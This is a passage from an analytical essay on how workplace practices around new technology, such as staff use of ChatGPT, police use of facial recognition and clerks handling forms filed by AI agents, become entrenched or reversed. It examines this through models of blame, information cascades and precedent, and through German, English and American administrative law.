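Those demonstrations are the best evidence of how the practice could have spread. The team had known for three or four months, perhaps longer, that the worker used ChatGPT, though no colleague admitted to copying the practice. The department then reviewed 796 cases that the work unit had handled over a year and found signs of ChatGPT in 100 of them.

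This figure could be too high or too low. Reviewers looked for signs such as American spelling, sophisticated language and oddly cheerful descriptions of families, and they sometimes disagreed about the same file. The unit's casework also had broader problems, which could produce some of the same defects. Careful users would have left fewer traces. The review does not show how many of the 100 cases were the original worker's.

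Across the department, nearly 900 of about 7,000 employees opened the ChatGPT website between July and December 2023. The logs recorded visits but not what anyone typed. In April 2024 the chief information officer emailed all of these employees to ask for examples of constructive and safe use. Ten replied with examples such as translation and writing an email macro.

The department's first rule on the subject was guidance issued on 25 October 2023. It told staff not to put client or case information into public AI tools and not to use them for child protection queries. But it also told staff to assess the risks themselves and weigh them against the benefits. In OVIC's view, this advice weakened the prohibitions. It gave a hurried employee some grounds for thinking that the prohibited uses might still be allowed. The department publicised the guidance in newsletters and emails, but OVIC found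 no evidence that it had trained staff in the skills the guidance called for.

OVIC decided that guidance alone could not manage the risk in child protection. In September 2024 it ordered the department to ban child protection staff from using such tools, and to block ChatGPT and 14 other named services by 5 November. The department also had to watch for similar new tools and stop staff from using Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software. Disobeying the order would have been a criminal offence. The department could already block websites, but OVIC found no sign that it had blocked any AI tool.

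The department accepted that it had breached the state's privacy principles and agreed to carry out the order. It disputed how common the practice was, calling the court report an isolated incident. That claim was too confident given the 100 files, though they do not disprove it.

### What has happened in Victoria since the order

The department had to maintain the block until 5 November 2026. Until then, it could ask OVIC to relax the order if it produced strong evidence of better safeguards. OVIC's *Annual Report 2024-25* (2025) restates the order but does not describe how well the block had worked.

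The 2023 shortcut remains unacceptable after that duty ends. The order set no end date for the direction telling staff not to use these tools. OVIC's *Use of publicly available Generative AI tools in the Victorian public sector* (2026) also covers the whole Victorian public sector. Under this guidance, staff should not enter personal information into public tools or use them to make decisions or assessments that may affect people. Although the document is only guidance, OVIC warns that entering personal information would probably breach the privacy principles, which are law.

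In one of its scenarios, an employee lets a public AI tool write an evaluation of a prisoner's parole application, and a supervisor notices the flawed reasoning and rewrites the report. The example is optimistic about supervisors, since the team manager in the child protection case signed the report.

For less sensitive work, the rules appear to have narrowed the practice. Staff may still use public tools with information that is already public or approved for release, if their organisation permits it. OVIC's *Use of enterprise Generative AI tools in the Victorian public sector* (2026) separately covers products that an organisation buys and secures. In 2024, 20 per cent of public organisations reported using generative AI and another 26 per cent planned to, according to OVIC's *Question on notice*, a set of written answers to the state parliament from 2026. Copilot was the most common tool,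 ahead of ChatGPT. Employees' general habit of drafting with AI is thus now officially accepted, but under conditions that rule out what the child protection worker did.

Those conditions are hard to police. When OVIC asked departments in 2024 how they were using AI, the government replied that organisations generally knew about their formal AI projects but far less about what individual employees did. OVIC has also received incident reports about staff entering personal information into public tools. The rule's effect on everyday practice is less clear than its effect on what is permitted.

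### What seems to separate the outcomes

A few selected cases can suggest what to look for, but they cannot show how often improvised practices survive. These cases came to light because a reporter obtained leaked data and a lawyer noticed odd prose. A manager who quietly writes a sensible habit into the staff manual attracts no such attention, so this record probably makes reversal look more common than it is.

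Publicity often came just before a decision. The Los Angeles police banned commercial facial recognition after BuzzFeed News asked about their searches. California's Department of Justice blocked Clearview's website after a similar inquiry, and the Washington National Guard removed the software from its course. Embarrassment was probably part of the reason, but some managers at these agencies had not known about the practice until a reporter asked, so they could not have made a rule earlier. In Victoria, the lawyer who read the court report alerted the department, which then reported itself to OVIC.

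Money already spent should make a practice harder to abandon, and the free trials fit that expectation. A department that had paid nothing and changed none of its procedures had little reason to keep the practice when the trial ended. There is little evidence that paying made departments more likely to continue. Police in Fort Wayne, Indiana, were paying $4,000 a year for Clearview but were still thinking of giving it up because it rarely returned a match. ICE paid far more and kept using it, but it may have paid because it found the software useful, in which case the contract doesn't explain why the practice lasted.

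Organised opponents had the most effect when they had authority over the officials. The American Civil Liberties Union, a campaigning legal organisation, sued Clearview in May 2020 under an Illinois privacy law, and ICE signed its contract with the company three months later. The lawsuit was against the supplier and gave the plaintiffs no say over what a federal agency bought. OVIC, by contrast, could issue an order to the department itself, with penalties for ignoring it.

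A body with authority must also be able to enforce its decisions. Alameda's elected leaders voted for a ban, but officers kept searching without the knowledge of city officials, who later said the free trials had made the use hard to track. Alameda's practice was the most entrenched of the American ones, although it had cost the city nothing and had almost no public support. The Victorian order required a technical block as well as an instruction, and reports every six months on whether the measures were working.

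The Victorian department could block a list of websites on its own computers, but a benefits office would have trouble stopping its clerks from accepting forms filled in by AI agents, because it would first have to recognise which forms came from an agent.

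## Models of how one decision becomes the standard answer

The clerks in a benefits office may all come to send back forms from AI agents for several reasons. They may fear blame, copy one another, or follow the office's past rulings. They may also have stopped accepting such forms before they could learn that most were harmless. Economists and mathematicians have modeled each of these mechanisms, though for other purposes. Their models show how little it takes to start a practice. Each mechanism has a different remedy.

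### Unequal blame

Suppose an AI agent does harm in 1 per cent of the cases in which a clerk admits it. The public gains 100 from each harmless admission and loses 2,000 from each harmful one. These figures are invented, and only their proportions matter. Each admission has an expected gain of 99 (99 per cent of 100) and an expected loss of 20 (1 per cent of 2,000). Refusing the agent brings no gain or loss, so the clerk should admit it.

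The official's own stakes differ from the public's. She gets credit of 1 when an admitted agent works and blame of 500 when it does harm. Someone challenges 2 per cent of her refusals, and each challenge brings her blame of 50 for having been wrong. Admitting an agent brings her 5 in expected blame. Refusing brings her 1 in expected blame and loses her 0.99 in expected credit, for a total of 1.99. Refusal is therefore safer for her, although it is worse for the public. Finding out how often real officials choose this way would take surveys and experiments.

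Either of two changes would reverse her choice. If the blame for harm fell from 500 to 150, her expected loss from admitting would be 1.5, less than the 1.99 from refusing. If people challenged 10 per cent of refusals, her expected loss from refusing would be 5.99, more than the 5 from admitting.

Both changes work only because this agent is fairly safe. The public benefits from any agent that does harm in fewer than one case in 21, and the clerk's limit is still far stricter.

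| Situation | Highest harm rate at which admitting pays |
|---|---|
| For the public | 4.8% |
| For the clerk, at first | 0.4% |
| For the clerk, with blame for harm cut to 150 | 1.3% |
| For the clerk, with 10% of refusals challenged | 1.2% |

After either reform, the clerk would still refuse an agent that did harm in 2 per cent of cases, even though it would be worth admitting. Her limit would match the public's only if the blame for harm fell to 41 or people challenged about 46 per cent of refusals.

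The result depends on the assumption that people trace harm back to the clerk but seldom contest a refusal. Drug regulation seems to fit this assumption. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015), in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, argue that the US Food and Drug Administration gives far too much weight to the harm it might cause by approving a drug relative to the harm from withholding one, and that its wish to avoid blame makes this worse. Similarly, Tetlock and Boettger (1994), in *Accountability amplifies the status quo effect when change creates victims*, argue that having to answer for a decision makes people favor the status quo more strongly when change would harm someone.

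In *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency*, Prendergast (2003) assumes that people complain when an official wrongly refuses them something but not when the official wrongly grants it. Managers mostly investigate cases where someone has complained, so officials have a reason to give people what they want. For example, a police officer might decline to make an arrest to avoid a complaint of wrongful arrest.

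Whether the clerk is too strict or too lenient therefore depends on who notices her mistakes. If she turns away a resident's agent, the resident can fill in the form by hand, which is usually less trouble than complaining. A bank customer will complain if an agent misdirects their money. In both cases the official has reason to refuse the agent. But if an agent quietly overstates a resident's entitlement, the resident has no reason to report it, and a clerk who fears complaints may be too lenient.

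*Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* (Leaver, 2007) models officials who face an organised interest group, such as a regulated company that publicises its regulator's mistake if the decision was too tough but stays silent if it was too generous. Less able regulators are then generous too often, because generosity hides their errors. Leaver tested the idea on the state commissions that regulate American electricity companies, reasoning that commissioners with longer terms worry less about their reputations. Commissions with longer terms opened more price reviews when companies' costs were falling, and an extra year of term was associated with savings of roughly $20 a year for the average household. By the same logic, officials may approve an agent from a large developer with a press office when they would refuse one from an obscure developer.

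Relying on more complaints as a remedy also has drawbacks. In Prendergast's model, an agency whose staff fear complaints does best to ignore some legitimate ones and to check more of the cases nobody has complained about. It also lets decisions take longer, because an official who is surer of the facts is less tempted to give in. A slow decision may be little better than a refusal for a resident who needs grocery money this month.

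### Information cascades

Blame can lead clerks who have never met to give the same answer. In an information cascade, clerks instead learn from one another, and they can all be wrong even though each is trying to be right. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) sets out the standard model.

Suppose agents of a certain kind are safe to admit, but the clerks do not know this and at first think it as likely as not. The clerks decide one after another. Each has private evidence, such as a quick look at the form, that points to the right answer 70 per cent of the time. Each can also see what earlier clerks decided, but not why.

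The first clerk has only her own evidence, so she follows it. The second can infer her evidence from her decision. If his own evidence agrees with hers, he makes the same decision. If it conflicts, the two cancel out and he tosses a coin. The first two decisions can then turn out in three ways.

| First two decisions | Probability | What the third clerk does |
|---|---|---|
| Both admit | 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3 × ½) = 0.595 | Admits, whatever her own evidence |
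| Both refuse | 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7 × ½) = 0.195 | Refuses, whatever her own evidence |
| One of each | 0.21 | Starts afresh, like the first clerk |

The third clerk has good reason to ignore her own evidence when the first two agree. If both admitted and her evidence points to refusal, the chance that admission is right is still about 57 per cent, so she admits. She would have admitted whatever she had found, so her decision gives the fourth clerk no new information. The fourth clerk is therefore in the same position and makes the same choice, as does every clerk after that.

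When the first two clerks disagree, the process begins again with the next two. Every cascade therefore starts with a matching pair, and the chance that the pair is wrong is 0.195 / (0.195 + 0.595), or 24.7 per cent. About a quarter of such offices would end up refusing an agent they should admit. The chance that no cascade has begun is 21 per cent after two clerks, 4.4 per cent after four and 0.04 per cent after ten.

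A clerk working alone would be wrong 30 per cent of the time, so watching colleagues helps only slightly. If the clerks could pool all their evidence, a large office would almost certainly find the right answer. If each clerk's evidence is right only 60 per cent of the time, the wrong cascade forms 37 per cent of the time. This may be closer to the case of a clerk who has never dealt with an agent.

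The outcome of a cascade also depends on the order in which evidence arrives. If the first two clerks have favourable evidence and the next two have unfavourable evidence, everyone admits, but if the same evidence arrives in reverse order, everyone refuses.

Letting the best-informed clerk decide first makes a wrong standard answer more likely. If her evidence is right 71 per cent of the time and everyone else's 70 per cent, the second clerk defers to her, and the whole office then relies on one person's evidence. The risk rises from about 25 to 29 per cent. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a survey of thirty years of this research, gives examples of courts that guard against this. Judges of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, voted from most junior to most senior, and some US Navy courts still use a similar order.

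The model assumes that clerks see earlier decisions but not the reasons for them. Talking would help, but Bikhchandani and colleagues show that a wrong cascade can still last forever if each clerk sees all the earlier decisions but hears only the previous clerk's evidence. The model also assumes that clerks choose from a short list of answers. On a continuous scale, each clerk's choice would reflect small differences in evidence, and later clerks could learn from them.

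Adding a single option may not help. Suppose clerks can also take a middle course, such as holding the form until head office replies, and the loss from an error rises with the square of its size. In the survey's version, a clerk who acts on evidence that is right 70 per cent of the time has an expected loss of 0.3, while the middle course has a loss of only 0.25. The first clerk therefore holds the form whatever her evidence suggests. The next clerk learns nothing from this and holds his too, and the office can go on holding forms indefinitely.

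The survey also cites evidence of such behavior outside the models. In field experiments, professionals at the Chicago Board of Trade followed other people's mistakes against their own information. In research on transplants, patients turned down good kidneys because earlier patients in the queue had done so. A clerk who receives an application with another office's refusal on file is in much the same position as those patients.

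### Copying past rulings

Sometimes an official looks for a similar earlier case and decides the same way, without asking whether the earlier decision was right. A Pólya urn is a simple model of this. The urn starts with one ball marked "admit" and one marked "refuse". For each new case, the official draws a ball at random, decides accordingly, and puts it back with another ball of the same kind. The balls represent past rulings, so each decision makes the same decision more likely next time.

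The first decision is made by chance, with refusal and admission equally likely. If the clerk refuses, the urn then holds two "refuse" balls and one "admit" ball, so the chance of refusal in the next case rises from 1/2 to 2/3. After a second refusal, it rises to 3/4.

Later decisions matter much less. Once the office has decided 100 cases and the urn is evenly split, one more refusal raises the chance of the next by only half a percentage point. The refusal rate settles, but the model gives no way to predict where. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (Pemantle, 2007) gives the result that, starting from one ball of each kind, every long-run rate between 0 and 100 per cent is equally likely.

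Two offices with identical cases will therefore usually settle at different rates, and the average gap between them is 33 percentage points. In the urn model, one office in 11 refuses all of its first ten cases, compared with about one in a thousand if clerks decided each case by tossing a fair coin. An auditor who compared the two offices might look for a difference in their clients or managers, even though there is none.

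A settled rate is not necessarily a de facto policy. An office that refuses half of all agent-filed forms every year has a stable rate, but a resident still cannot predict what will happen to the next form. Only one office in five would come to make at least 90 per cent of its decisions the same way. Copying of this kind explains lasting differences between offices better than it explains uniform practice within one.

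The result depends heavily on how many rulings the office starts with. If it already has ten admissions and ten refusals that clerks regard as relevant, its long-run refusal rate has a more than 90 per cent chance of falling between 30 and 70 per cent. The first few rulings matter most when a technology is unfamiliar, unless clerks agree that an existing category, such as an authorised representative, covers it.

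The model also leaves out anything that counteracts this reinforcement. In a variant named after Bernard Friedman, each draw adds some balls of the drawn kind and a smaller number of the other. Pemantle reports that the share always returns to one half, however small the smaller number is, even if each draw adds 1,000 balls of the drawn kind and one of the other. An appeals body that regularly reversed a few rulings might have this effect and make offices' rulings more alike again.

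An office could take a very long time to approach an even split. If each ruling adds nine balls to its own side and one to the other, the office must decide about 32 times as many cases to halve its distance from that split. With 1,000 balls to one, no office would ever handle enough cases. An even split is also not the right answer in any sense, because neither version of the model includes the merits of the cases.

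### Missing feedback after a refusal

A clerk who wrongly admits an agent may later discover her mistake if it does harm, but a clerk who wrongly refuses one never learns what it would have done. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call the resulting bias the hot stove effect. They show that people and organisations that repeat what has worked will become biased against risky and novel options, even if they don't dislike risk or change.

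This could happen with the agent from the blame example, which does harm 1 per cent of the time. Suppose 1,000 clerks care only about the public's gains and losses, and each judges the agent by their own records. Refusal is the right policy only if the harm rate is above 4.8 per cent. By chance, about 182 of the clerks will see a harmful case among their first 20. When they do, their records will show a harm rate of at least 5 per cent, so they will stop admitting the agent and have no new cases that could improve its record.

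The opposite mistake, admitting a harmful agent, does not last. If clerks start by admitting an agent that does harm in 10 per cent of cases, 88 per cent of them will have seen harm within 20 cases. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, from a site critical of the drug regulator, likewise argues that approving a harmful drug is a self-correcting error, while refusing a beneficial one is not.

This effect can occur without a complete ban. Denrell (2020), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, describes a learner who tries something twice, then ten more times if the average result was good but only once more if it was bad. Even though the true average is exactly zero, the learner ends up with a negative average 58.7 per cent of the time, because ten more results dilute early good luck much more than one more result dilutes early bad luck.

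Denrell shows that even learners who allow for the size of the sample mostly end up too pessimistic, although they are right on average because a minority are too optimistic by enough to balance the rest. In an office where the majority's view becomes the practice, that practice would be too pessimistic even though the average view was right.

Contrary to the assumption above, a clerk can sometimes still get evidence about agents after refusing one. If she returns an agent's form and the resident files it again by hand, she could compare the two versions to see whether the agent made mistakes, though a clerk with a full queue is unlikely to do so unless asked. She could also learn from another office that admits agents.

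People may be slow to notice improvement even when they have full information. *Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments* reports an experiment in which people chose between options, one of which got better or worse over time. Those who saw only the results of their own choices picked the best option 67 per cent of the time when the changing option was getting worse, but only 44 per cent when it was improving. For those who also saw what the rejected option would have paid, the figures were 64 and 52 per cent, so missing feedback seems to explain about half of the gap. AI agents improve quickly, so a clerk who refused a clumsy one last year may go on refusing its better successors, even when she can see evidence that they are better.

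Denrell and March found that the bias shrinks when people learn more slowly or less precisely, because they do not give up on an option after one bad result. But they also persist longer with bad options. An office that gives every agent 20 more chances after a harmful case will keep some good agents it would otherwise have rejected, but the bad agents will harm more people.

### How new evidence breaks a cascade

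Cascades are more fragile than they look. If the hundredth clerk in line admits an agent against her own evidence, she is, like the third, only 57 per cent sure she is right, because the 96 clerks between them added no information. Bikhchandani and colleagues prove that public evidence can make the next clerk use her own judgement again, even if it is slightly weaker than one clerk's private evidence.

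They also calculated how much occasional public evidence helps. When private evidence is right 75 per cent of the time, 81 per cent of groups end up in the correct cascade. That share rises to 86 per cent if an average of one further piece of evidence becomes public during 1,000 decisions, and to 98 per cent with ten. A published trial of an agent or an audit of a few dozen forms could therefore correct many offices, if the clerks hear of it.

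Weak public evidence released before anyone has decided can leave later clerks worse off, because they all follow it and their decisions never reveal what they know themselves. Once a cascade has begun, any public evidence is welcome. A vague early memo from head office may therefore do more harm than the same memo sent six months later.

Even the suspicion that circumstances have changed can end a cascade. In one of the 1992 paper's examples, after 100 people have decided, there is a 5 per cent chance that the right answer has changed. The next person goes back to relying on private evidence, and the group switches its behavior more than 9 per cent of the time, nearly twice as often as the right answer changes. New versions of AI agents appear every few months, so clerks have a good reason to reconsider how they handle them. If cascades were the only mechanism, practices involving agents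 would probably change often, and sometimes for no good reason.

This fragility depends on clerks knowing that their colleagues were copying. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe models in which people mistake each decision for an independent judgement, so they grow more certain with every repetition and may become sure of the wrong answer. A manager who defends a practice because 200 clerks agreed on it makes this mistake if 198 of them were following the first two.

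New evidence has much less effect on decisions driven by fear of blame. If a trial showed that the agent does harm in 0.5 per cent of cases rather than 1 per cent, the self-interested clerk would still refuse it, because her limit is 0.4 per cent. The trial would have no effect on a clerk who only copies past rulings. If an office ignores good public evidence, there is reason to suspect something other than a cascade.

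### When officials cannot see each other's decisions

A cascade requires people to observe earlier decisions, and frontline officials often cannot. A benefits clerk does not see files in the next county, and a bank's compliance officers have to keep their decisions confidential. The model fits the airlines' head offices better. American Airlines banned humanoid robots after three competitors did, although it knew of no incident on its own flights. It may have treated their bans as evidence of danger, and it may also have feared blame if a robot's battery caught fire on the one large airline that still allowed them.

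A cascade can form even when people see only some of the earlier decisions. Bikhchandani and colleagues discuss a case in which each person sees only one earlier decision, picked at random. Once that decision is more reliable than a person's own evidence, everyone copies the decision they see, and the group stops learning.

Sometimes people can see admissions but not refusals, as with the robots that flew on Southwest while others were quietly turned away at check-in. If officials don't know how many colleagues have already had to decide whether to accept an agent, a cascade of refusals cannot start, because they see nothing to copy. But if they know that agents have been around for a year and have never heard of an office accepting one, they can infer that others have refused, which has the same effect as seeing a refusal.

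One advantage of isolation is that officials who do not see what others decided must use their own evidence, which makes their decisions more informative to anyone who later collects them. An agency could ask several offices to handle agent-filed forms separately for a few months before comparing results. It would learn far more than if each office had copied the last.

Unequal blame and missing feedback can lead officials to the same decision without any contact between them. If most clerks face the same penalties, most will refuse agents, and an outsider may mistake this for copying or for a shared judgement about safety. The mechanisms can also combine. A clerk who sees a colleague refuse an agent may take it as evidence of a problem, even though the colleague would have refused any agent to avoid blame. If that colleague had admitted the agent, her decision would be much stronger evidence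 about it, because she would have risked blame.

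## Law: when an office's practice starts to bind it

Blame, copying and missing feedback can all keep a practice going without giving residents a right to insist on it, but a court sometimes gives them that right. If a benefits office has accepted forms from AI agents for years, judges may require it to keep treating similar applicants alike, to warn people before it stops, or to explain why it stopped. The remedies available depend on the country, but in Germany, England and the United States, a resident can get very little if the practice was unlawful all along.

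### Germany: constant practice and the equality clause

Article 3(1) of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, makes everyone equal before the law. German courts infer from this that an office with discretion may not decide a type of case one way for years and then decide the next one differently without a good reason. Lawyers call this *Selbstbindung der Verwaltung* ("self-binding of the administration"). A teaching case from the legal publisher Mohr Siebeck (2026) lists three conditions for a claim: the office has a lawful practice, the applicant falls within it, and there is no objective reason to depart from it.

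A claim of this kind can succeed even when the ordinary legal remedies are no longer available. In February 2014 a man promised the city of Heilbronn that he would support three family members from Syria. The local jobcentre later billed him €34,950.05 for benefits it had paid them. He did not sue in time, so the bill became final. The VGH Baden-Württemberg (2025), the state's higher administrative court, found that he had none of the usual grounds for reopening the case. The court still ordered the jobcentre to reopen the case and cancel the €15,919.41 still in dispute, because the jobcentre's own practice, together with the equality clause, left it no discretion to refuse.

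Bavaria's higher administrative court (VGH München) held in *Erfolgloser Antrag auf Zulassung der Berufung in einem zuwendungsrechtlichen Verfahren* (2025) that a practice can bind an office without any particular number of cases, and that a first decision can be enough. One ruling can therefore make the next similar ruling compulsory, not just more likely, as in the urn model.

The same judgment limits a single official's power to start a new practice. An organisation that had to repay €30,730.91 from an EU-funded integration grant pointed to an official's email that seemed to support a more generous calculation. The court replied that a decision that departs from existing practice can create a new one only if the authority approves or tolerates it, and that an informal email counts for even less. VGH München (2026) also left it to the grant recipient to prove that a different practice existed,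 which is hard for an outsider because the office holds the files.

An office may also end a practice. The Bundesverwaltungsgericht (2021), Germany's highest administrative court, rejected a federal police officer's claim for a bonus of €15,401.68. He had received the bonus for serving in Afghanistan in 2012 and 2013, when the interior ministry was trying to keep 200 police officers there. Once the ministry had met that target and expected to need only 42, it ended the bonus from January 2015. He went back to Afghanistan in May 2015 and asked for the bonus again. The court held that self-binding obliges the ministry to judge all cases by the same standards but lets it change those standards for the future. It also approved the ministry's decision to keep paying the bonus to officers who were already posted or preparing to leave when it announced the change.

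According to Mohr Siebeck's *Gleichmaessigkeit der Verwaltung durch Verwaltungsvorschriften* (2025), even constant practice does not bind an office that is only interpreting a legal rule. This limit could decide many disputes about AI agents. If the law lets an office choose which filing methods to accept, the office can bind itself by accepting filings from agents. But if the question is whether the word "applicant" in a statute covers someone whose software files the form, a court will answer it independently, regardless of how many such forms clerks have accepted.

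### England: settled practice and legitimate expectation

English courts ask what the people affected could fairly expect. The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, considered this question in a case reported in 1985 about GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. GCHQ had encouraged its staff to join trade unions since 1947 and had a well-established practice of consulting those unions. In January 1984 the government announced a ban on the unions without consulting anyone. The unions argued that decades of consultation had given them a legitimate expectation of being consulted.

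The judges accepted that a regular practice can create an expectation of being consulted, just as an express promise can. The unions still lost. *Exercise of Prerogative Power is Reviewable*, a note on the case, explains that national security justified the failure to consult, which would otherwise have been unfair.

The practice had given the unions a right to be heard before the ban, but not a right to stop it. Lord Diplock, one of the judges, described a somewhat broader principle. If an authority has let someone enjoy a benefit, that person may expect to keep it until the authority gives them rational grounds for withdrawing it and a chance to comment on those grounds.

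Since *Coughlan*, a Court of Appeal case reported in 2001, English courts have sometimes protected the benefit itself. A health authority had promised a small group of severely disabled people that they could stay in a particular home for life, and the court held it to the promise. Moffett's *Resiling From Legitimate Expectations* notes that an authority can also make such a representation implicitly, through past practice. It also notes that the Court of Appeal had returned to the doctrine in detail at least eleven times. Lawyers still disagree about when the stronger protection applies, although *Stuck at a Crossroad* (2021) argues that at least the core case can be stated fairly clearly. A clerk's habit of accepting forms seems unlike *Coughlan* because nobody has promised anything and thousands of people could claim the benefit.

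### The United States: a duty to explain the change

American federal agencies have more freedom to change course, provided they do it openly. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *FCC v. Fox Television Stations, Inc.* (2009). For years the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses broadcasters, had not acted against isolated expletives. In 2004 it announced that even one could be indecent. It then applied the new policy to expletives that Cher and Nicole Richie had used on air at awards shows in 2002 and 2003, though it did not penalise the broadcaster.

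The Court held that an agency must acknowledge that it is changing its position and give good reasons for the new policy. It need not persuade a judge that the new policy is better than the old one. It must explain more if the change contradicts facts it found earlier or if people have come to rely heavily on the old policy. The FCC passed this test because it had openly disowned its earlier rulings.

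Most of those rulings had come from staff. The FCC's enforcement bureau had decided that an expletive by the singer Bono at the 2003 Golden Globes was not indecent, and the commissioners overruled it. They said the old leniency rested only on staff decisions and on passing remarks of their own. The case suggests that staff decisions can be part of a policy that an agency must acknowledge when it changes course, but do little to prevent the change. The broadcasters won on a different ground in 2012, when the Supreme Court set aside the findings against them because the FCC had not given fair notice before the broadcasts.

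The U.S. Supreme Court's *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments, LLC* (2025) shows how hard it is to prove that an agency has changed its position. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had refused more than a million applications to sell flavoured e-cigarette products. Two of the companies complained that the FDA had judged them by stricter standards than its guidance had led them to expect. The justices unanimously found no change of position on scientific evidence, product comparisons or types of device. They treated the refusals as following naturally from guidance that had committed the agency to little.

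The Court also rejected the companies' claim to have relied on the FDA's enforcement priorities. It said that a belief about how an agency will probably use its discretion is not a serious reliance interest, and contrasted the claim with an earlier case in which an industry had relied on a policy for decades. It left open whether the duty to explain covers changes from non-binding guidance. However, the FDA had told applicants that their marketing plans would be "critical" and then had not considered them. The agency no longer disputed that this was an error, and the Court sent the case back for a decision on whether the error mattered.

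In The Regulatory Review's *Nothing to See Here, Move Along* (2025), a critic of the judgment objects that when agencies make policy case by case, the public has to piece the rules together from whatever decisions it can find. The objection is stronger for frontline benefits decisions, which are usually confidential.

### How a consistent reading gains weight in court

A practice can also affect what judges think a statute means. In *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944), the Supreme Court said that an agency's reading of a law deserves weight according to how thorough, well reasoned and consistent it is. For forty years this rule was overshadowed by a stronger one, *Chevron*, which required judges to accept any reasonable agency reading of an ambiguous statute. The Court overruled *Chevron* in June 2024 and told judges to interpret statutes themselves, as the Congressional Research Service's *Loper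 Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024) explains.

Courts may still respect an agency's view of a statute. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, the U.S. Supreme Court noted that courts traditionally did so especially when the agency adopted its interpretation around the time the statute was passed and kept to it.

How much this helps an agency is unsettled. SCOTUSblog counted nine approving citations of *Skidmore* in the *Loper Bright* opinions, and *Skidmore in the Post-Loper Bright Era of Environmental Law* (Jacobi and Mickel, 2025) argues that *Skidmore* now has a central role. Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Courts Wrestling With Agency Leeway After Chevron's End* describes appeals courts that use the *Skidmore* factors without naming the case. In the same article, Eric Bolinder, a law professor who had argued against the government in *Loper Bright*,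 says *Skidmore* applies only to interpretations that date from the law's passage and have not changed since.

On Bolinder's view, a practice of accepting AI agents would carry no legal weight under a benefits statute written decades before the agents existed. A broader view would not give it much more weight, because a clerk who accepts a form without comment gives a judge no reasoning to evaluate. The Supreme Court considered more formal frontline rulings in *United States v. Mead* (2001), which concerned tariff classifications. Forty-six customs offices issued 10,000 to 15,000 of these a year. The Court denied them *Chevron* deference but allowed each as much weight as its reasoning justified.

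### Mistaken advice and unlawful favours

When someone relies on an official's approval of something the law forbids, American courts generally leave the loss with that person. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Federal Crop Ins Corporation v. Merrill* (1947), wheat growers had applied for federal crop insurance on 460 acres, 400 of which they were reseeding after a winter crop. The insurer's local committee told them that the whole crop was insurable. A published regulation excluded reseeded wheat, but the growers did not know of it. When drought destroyed most of the crop, the insurer refused to pay for the reseeded part, and the Court upheld the refusal. The Court said that anyone dealing with the government bears the risk that its agent has not stayed "within the bounds of his authority". Justice Jackson dissented, arguing that the government should meet the same standard of exactness that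 it demands of farmers.

In *OPM v. Richmond* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to a retired Navy welder with a disability pension. He asked how much he could earn without losing it, and an employee gave him an outdated rule. He followed the advice, earned too much and lost six months of payments. Under the Constitution, public money may be spent only as a statute allows, so the employee's error could not entitle him to payments that Congress had not authorized. The Court declined to rule that an official's word can never bind the government, which leaves some room for claims that are not about money.

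German law reaches a similar result by requiring the practice to be lawful. An office that has wrongly granted a benefit to a hundred people does not have to repeat the mistake for the next applicant, under a principle known as "no equality in injustice". In England, *Western Fish Products v Penwith District Council* (reported in 1981) established that a planning officer's assurance generally cannot stop a council from exercising its statutory powers.

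These rules protect the legislature, since otherwise a careless or corrupt clerk could rewrite a statute case by case. But they put the loss on the person least able to check the official's advice. The wheat growers would have had to find the exclusion in the *Federal Register*, and the pensioner had been careful enough to ask.

### How compliance officers' reading of a law can become the law

The doctrines above restrain public authorities. A bank or airline can normally change its practice whenever its contracts and consumer law allow, so a company's practice can become legally binding only in some other way. The American sociologist Lauren Edelman described one such process, which she called legal endogeneity, in which the organisations a law regulates help determine what it requires.

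Her main example is the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which prohibits discrimination at work but does not spell out what an employer must do to comply. Personnel managers and compliance officers filled the gap with grievance procedures, formal evaluations and anti-harassment policies. These spread among employers until professionals regarded having them as compliance. Lawyers then cited them in court, and judges eventually began to treat having them as evidence that an employer had not discriminated, sometimes without asking whether they worked. Employers could then cite the judgments as proof that the law called for these procedures.

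In *When organizations rule* (2011), Edelman, Krieger and colleagues studied how judges treated employers' own procedures in a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. They recorded whether a judge merely mentioned a procedure, treated it as relevant to whether the employer had discriminated, or deferred to it, which meant inferring fair treatment from the procedure's existence without examining whether it was adequate. Deference became more common over the period. It was most likely when the employee had little power and when the legal theory required the judge to assess the organisation without direct evidence of discrimination.

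Using the same data, Krieger, Best and Edelman found in *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (2015) that employers were much more likely to win when judges deferred uncritically to such procedures.

The main objection is that judicial opinions are a poor sample of disputes and an imperfect record of why judges decide as they do. Most claims settle or end without an opinion, so the trend could partly reflect changes in which cases produced opinions. A judge who already finds the employee's evidence weak may mention the grievance procedure only as a further reason, so the employee would have lost without the deference. Some of the procedures may also have reduced discrimination. From 1998 the Supreme Court allowed employers to cite anti-harassment policies in their defence, so some judges late in the sample were following precedent. That precedent is equally consistent with Edelman's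 theory, because the Court had adopted a device that employers had popularised. There is strong evidence that employers' procedures entered judges' reasoning, but weaker evidence of how many cases they decided.

Nobody has run a comparable test on AI agents, but the same conditions exist in bank compliance. Suppose a law requires banks to take "reasonable" steps to confirm who ordered a payment but does not mention agents. One bank's compliance officers decide to phone the customer about every payment an agent starts. Consultants recommend the call to other banks, and after a few years most make it. When a customer sues over a fraudulent payment, the judge finds that the bank acted reasonably because it followed the usual procedure. A bank that uses a better but unusual check would now face more legal risk than one that makes the call. If the banks had copied one another, as in an information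 cascade, the judge would also be mistaking one department's early guess for the industry's considered view.

### An office that stops accepting AI-filed applications

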